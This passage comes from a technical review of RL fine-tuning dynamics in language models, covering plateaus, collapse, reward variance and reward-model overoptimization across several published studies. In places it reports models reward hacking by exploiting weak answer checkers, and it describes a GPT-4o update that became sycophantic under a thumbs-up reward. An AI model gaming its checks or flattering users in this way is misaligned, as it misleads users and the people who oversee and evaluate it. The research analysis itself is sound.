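|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | Falls first | Often already low | Shrinks, but may spike late | No change expected | Stalls; falls if other updates do harm |
| Numerical mismatch | Can remain high | No reliable pattern | Spikes during or after the fall | Grows first | Falls after the gap grows |
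| Stale rollouts | Can remain high (expected) | No reliable pattern | May spike (expected) | Grows between sampler updates; shrinks when both engines load the same weights | Falls sooner with longer delays (expected) |
| Void turns | Can remain high (expected) | Rises in later turns | Spikes repeatedly | May grow on unlikely tokens (expected) | Becomes unstable, then falls |
| Penalties that spill over | Present in the affected groups | Rises slowly, then surges | Normal at first, then explodes | No change expected | Rises while correct answers become less likely, then collapses |
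| Persistent SFT loss | Falls as answers become alike (expected) | Collapses | No reliable pattern | No change expected | Rises briefly, then declines |

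## Whether the same phases appear across tasks and models

Researchers published most of the runs in the last two sections because something went wrong, so those runs can't show how common the three-phase pattern is. Runs published for other reasons are a better guide. Comparing runs fairly means checking each one for an early correction of faults left by SFT, a plateau, a shortcut, a loss of reward variance and a collapse. It also means not treating an event as absent when nobody measured it.

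### Long runs in mathematics

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already been trained on larger models' solutions. It used plain GRPO with groups of eight, right-or-wrong rewards, a constant learning rate and no KL penalty. Its one addition was a higher upper clipping threshold of 0.28. The first model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, ran for 4,380 steps, and its average score on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. The second, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, ran for 3,440 steps with the same settings, and its average rose from 56.7% to 64.3%.

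The first model's run began with a correction, as its answers shortened from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000. After that it departed from the pattern. Average reward climbed from about −0.6 to +0.4 without a long plateau. If a wrong answer scores −1, as in *DAPO*, that is a rise from 20% to 70% correct. Late in training, entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 with no trend.

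He, Qu and colleagues didn't report how many groups had equal rewards. To compare computing costs, they assumed that about half the groups sampled from this starting model would contain only correct or only incorrect answers, a figure they took from another project. If that was true of their run, the model improved for thousands of steps while a large share of its groups provided no signal.

The same model did reach a plateau when He, Qu and colleagues changed the reward. With a penalty on very long answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50%, compared with 55% in the original run. Adding a more lenient answer checker as well lowered the plateau to 45%. The curves separated only after about 2,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed the difference. They blame lost exploration, because entropy dropped to between 0.5 and 0.6 in both altered runs. But lost exploration can't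 account for the drop from 50% to 45%, since the two altered runs had similar entropy. They didn't try the lenient checker without the penalty.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) also saw fairly constant entropy in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO for 500 steps. Training reward started above 80% for Qwen and at about 60% for Llama, and kept rising for both. Qwen's answers shortened from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700. Average math scores rose from 52.2 to 57.0 for Qwen and from 33.9 to 43.7 for Llama.

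In Cui and colleagues' runs, which started from base models, most of the entropy disappeared within 200 steps. The steep early fall may therefore be more typical of RL on base models than of RL after SFT on long solutions, although some of Aphale and Liu's fine-tuned models also lost entropy quickly.

Most of the improvement can still come early. When Limozin and colleagues cut RL to 50 steps and raised the learning rate fivefold, Qwen reached 55.6 and achieved about 70% of the full run's gain.

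Their main finding was that a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had discarded part of the gradient in some SFT runs since September 2024. A second bug, in other software, weighted the training examples wrongly. Fixing both raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. RL from a correctly trained checkpoint started with a higher reward and ended with a better score. Some differences between published RL runs may therefore come from faulty SFT rather than from RL itself.

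Training can also run out of useful prompts once the model answers them all correctly, because every group of responses then has equal rewards. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) reports that three base models reached 100% accuracy on their training data under a minimal setup, and that test accuracy rose by up to 50 points.

### Medical answers graded by rubric

The closest published match to a three-phase description comes from *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions about the heart, first with SFT and then with GRPO. At each GRPO step, the model wrote six answers to one question. A larger model checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it recommended emergency care, and a formula turned the results into a graded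 reward.

Their supplement describes three phases. Up to step 100, the model explored and its rewards varied widely. From then until step 500, it improved rapidly while the spread within groups shrank. It then plateaued until the run ended at step 1,000. They report no collapse.

The learning-rate schedule could explain much of this. The rate rose for the first 100 steps, the same length as the first phase, then fell steadily to about 56% of its peak by step 500. Because each step used only one question, the reward also depended heavily on which question came up. The main text describes a steady rise over the same 1,000 steps, so the boundaries between the phases are uncertain.

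The study's evidence for graded rewards is stronger. If the reward had been 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, only 21 of the 6,000 training answers would have received a reward above 0, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have had the same reward for every answer. Under the graded formulas, 62% of answers received a reward above 0.

Grading alone didn't guarantee a large gain, though. Accuracy on held-out questions was 36.2% after SFT and about 50% after RL with either of the team's own reward formulas, but only 39.6% and 41.2% with two other graded rewards. Ahmadi and colleagues credit a bonus for questions with many criteria, but that can't be the reason under GRPO as they describe it. The bonus multiplies the reward of all six answers to a question by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Their other successful formula also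 has no such bonus.

Answer length is a possible explanation. The two better models took almost 10 seconds per answer, compared with about 6 for the other two, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria. A clinician who reviewed 56 answers from the best model found 34 acceptable and 8 that could cause serious harm if followed. The clinician didn't review the SFT model's answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain in rubric scores came from better medical quality.

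### Screens, scripts and structured output

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* contains one of the few direct measurements of a fading training signal. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to choose the next action on a phone screen, and to go back or stop when the requested step was impossible. Under plain GRPO, the share of answers with an advantage within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%. Late in training, most of the affected groups contained only right answers.

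GRPO still improved the agent, raising its success rate from 71.2% after SFT to 78.3% on impossible steps and from 60.6% to 64.4% on ordinary steps. A modified advantage formula that restored a signal to uniform groups brought the two rates to 80.2% and 65.6%. This added only about 13 successes on 677 impossible steps and 12 on 954 ordinary steps, so losing the signal seems to have reduced success only slightly.

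RL recovered only some of the performance lost during SFT. When the researchers trained the agent on one collection of phone recordings and tested it on another, its success rate on ordinary steps fell from 53.3% to 32.7% after SFT, then rose to 35.1% after RL. When they swapped the collections, it fell from 61.5% to 46.4%, then rose to 50.7%.

Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPER*, found a similar partial recovery. They trained Qwen3-8B to write scripts that install everything a software project needs, and also tested it on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 tasks that take several turns. The original model solved 8 of these tasks. It solved 2 after SFT, 4 after SFT followed by RL, and 9 after RL alone. The counts are small, but they change in the same direction as in the card-game experiments.

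Kovrigin and colleagues ran RL for only 45 steps. Starting from the SFT model, reward rose and then levelled off. Starting from the base model, it was still rising slowly at the end. The reward came from GPT-4.1, which judged whether each script would work but didn't run it. They say GPT-4.1 rated the SFT model's scripts highly from the start, but when they ran scripts for 329 projects, about 192 crashed. An accurate judge would have given those scripts zero. Real performance did improve, from 13 working setups per attempt to 19, so the model wasn't just learning to score well with a lenient judge.

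In *RL-Struct* (2025), a model trained to write JSON, a standard data format, learned the syntax before the content. Format errors also disappeared first in the mathematics and household-agent runs.

In a comparison on structured output that controlled for difficulty, Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* (August 2026) found that room for improvement was not enough by itself to produce large gains from GRPO after SFT. This is expected for a model that fails every attempt, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts.

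### Learned reward models

The best-measured decline in true performance comes from a study that predates most RL with program-checked answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They had it compare pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those comparisons. They then used PPO to train GPT-3 models, already fine-tuned on human examples, against a proxy, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

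The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score returns to its starting level at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a run whose true reward peaks at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

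The curve resembles a plateau followed by a collapse, but it falls because the updates increasingly favour answers that the proxy scores too highly. The training signal hasn't vanished, since the proxy reward is still rising. Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall either. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, each extra point of proxy reward still brings half a point of true reward on average, so true reward would rise more slowly but never fall.

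Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it acted like stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings.

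*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their simplified model, the rise in true reward can't exceed

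$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true reward among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 37%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks over-optimising the proxy. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Those experiments selected or reweighted answers instead of running RL, so they provide evidence about the limit but not about the course of a training run.

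### The evidence side by side

| Run | Early correction | Plateau | Shortcut | Loss of reward variance | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, Qu and colleagues, mathematics | Answers shorter by step 1,000 | Only with a changed reward | Not measured | Not measured | None in 4,380 steps |
| Limozin and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen's answers shorter | None reported | Not measured | Not measured | None in 500 steps |
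| Ahmadi and colleagues, medicine | Fewer format errors, timing unknown | From step 500, as the learning rate fell | Not measured | Spread fell after step 100 | None in 1,000 steps |
| Phone-screen agent | Partial recovery, timing unknown | Not reported | Not measured | Near-zero advantages rose from 14% to 48% | None reported |
| Kovrigin and colleagues, setup scripts | Partial recovery, timing unknown | Yes, within 45 steps | Not measured | Not measured | None reported |
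| Gao and colleagues, learned reward | Not measured | True reward levels off | Yes | Not measured | True reward declines |
| Card game with changed rules | Partial recovery, timing unknown | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Further losses after the longest SFT |
| *Countdown-Code* | Not measured | In some models | Yes, in most models after contaminated SFT | Not measured | True reward fell in some models |
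| Train puzzles, weak checker | Not measured | True score flat after step 250 | Yes | Not measured | None reported |
| *RAGEN*, bandit and Sokoban | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Yes | Yes |
| Aphale and Liu, code | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Estimated only | Qwen yes, DeepSeek no |

No run in the table shows all five features. The researchers who measured shortcuts didn't report reward variance, and those who tracked reward variance didn't test for shortcuts. We therefore can't use these runs to test whether shortcuts make rewards equal, which is the link between the second and third phases in the three-phase picture.

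### What predicts the outcome

The starting success rate helps predict whether RL will make progress. On Llama, LUFFY, a method that mixes expert solutions into RL without a separate SFT stage, started near zero reward and stayed mostly flat for 500 steps. Prompt order can matter for the same reason. *SFT-Estimated Curriculum Learning for Rule-Based RLOO Fine-Tuning* (Felix, 2025), a student project, reports that a hand-made ordering of tasks led to a catastrophic collapse when rewards were rare. Ordering the tasks by how difficult they were for the SFT model, along with gentler training settings, prevented the collapse. Felix changed several settings at once and tested on only 50 prompts, so this is at most weak evidence that the ordering helped.

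However, the average success rate at the start of training predicts collapse poorly. The first model trained by He, Qu and colleagues probably began at about 20% and improved for 4,380 steps, while Aphale and Liu's Qwen model began at 15% to 19% and got worse. The two runs differed in task, entropy, batch size and clipping, among other things, and nobody has tested which difference mattered.

Graded rewards protect the learning signal by making ties less common, but they don't prevent shortcuts. A learned reward model almost never gives two different answers the same score, yet Gao and colleagues found that true reward still fell when they optimized against one.

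An exploitable checker is the clearest predictor of shortcuts. In the train puzzles, changing only the checker produced or prevented them. Such a checker doesn't always lead to shortcuts, though, as some *Countdown-Code* models never learned to exploit theirs.

More turns seem to increase the risk of collapse, as they did in SimpleTIR. The newer agent studies add little on this point because the phone-screen agent learned one step at a time from recorded episodes, and Kovrigin and colleagues' model wrote each script in a single attempt. Neither setup had the build-up of errors that makes long episodes hard to train on.

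Model family also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from those of size and earlier training. In *Countdown-Code*, one Llama model learned to hack and another hardly ever did. Aphale and Liu's stable model differed from their unstable one in size and starting ability as well as family.

Longer runs give late failures more time to appear, but step counts are a poor measure of length. He, Qu and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers per step, or about 9 million in the first run. Ahmadi and colleagues used 6,000 answers in their whole run, fewer than He, Qu and colleagues sampled in three steps. A plateau at step 500 in one run therefore doesn't contradict steady progress at step 4,000 in the other. If a short run doesn't collapse, that is also weak evidence that a longer one wouldn't, since one of the runs with mismatched engines fell to almost zero only after step 1,665.

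### Small models and missing frontier runs

All five of the newer studies in the table trained Qwen models, and only Limozin and colleagues also trained Llama, so much of the apparent agreement between studies may reflect Qwen's training data. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a much larger model would reach a plateau or find shortcuts at a similar point.

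Evidence from leading companies consists mostly of incidents and isolated figures. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model approve of almost anything users said. During RL, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards. Offline tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement before release. It withdrew the update after three days. A shortcut can therefore survive in a widely used model whose training looked healthy, but this case doesn't show when the habit began to spread or whether the model had stopped improving by then.
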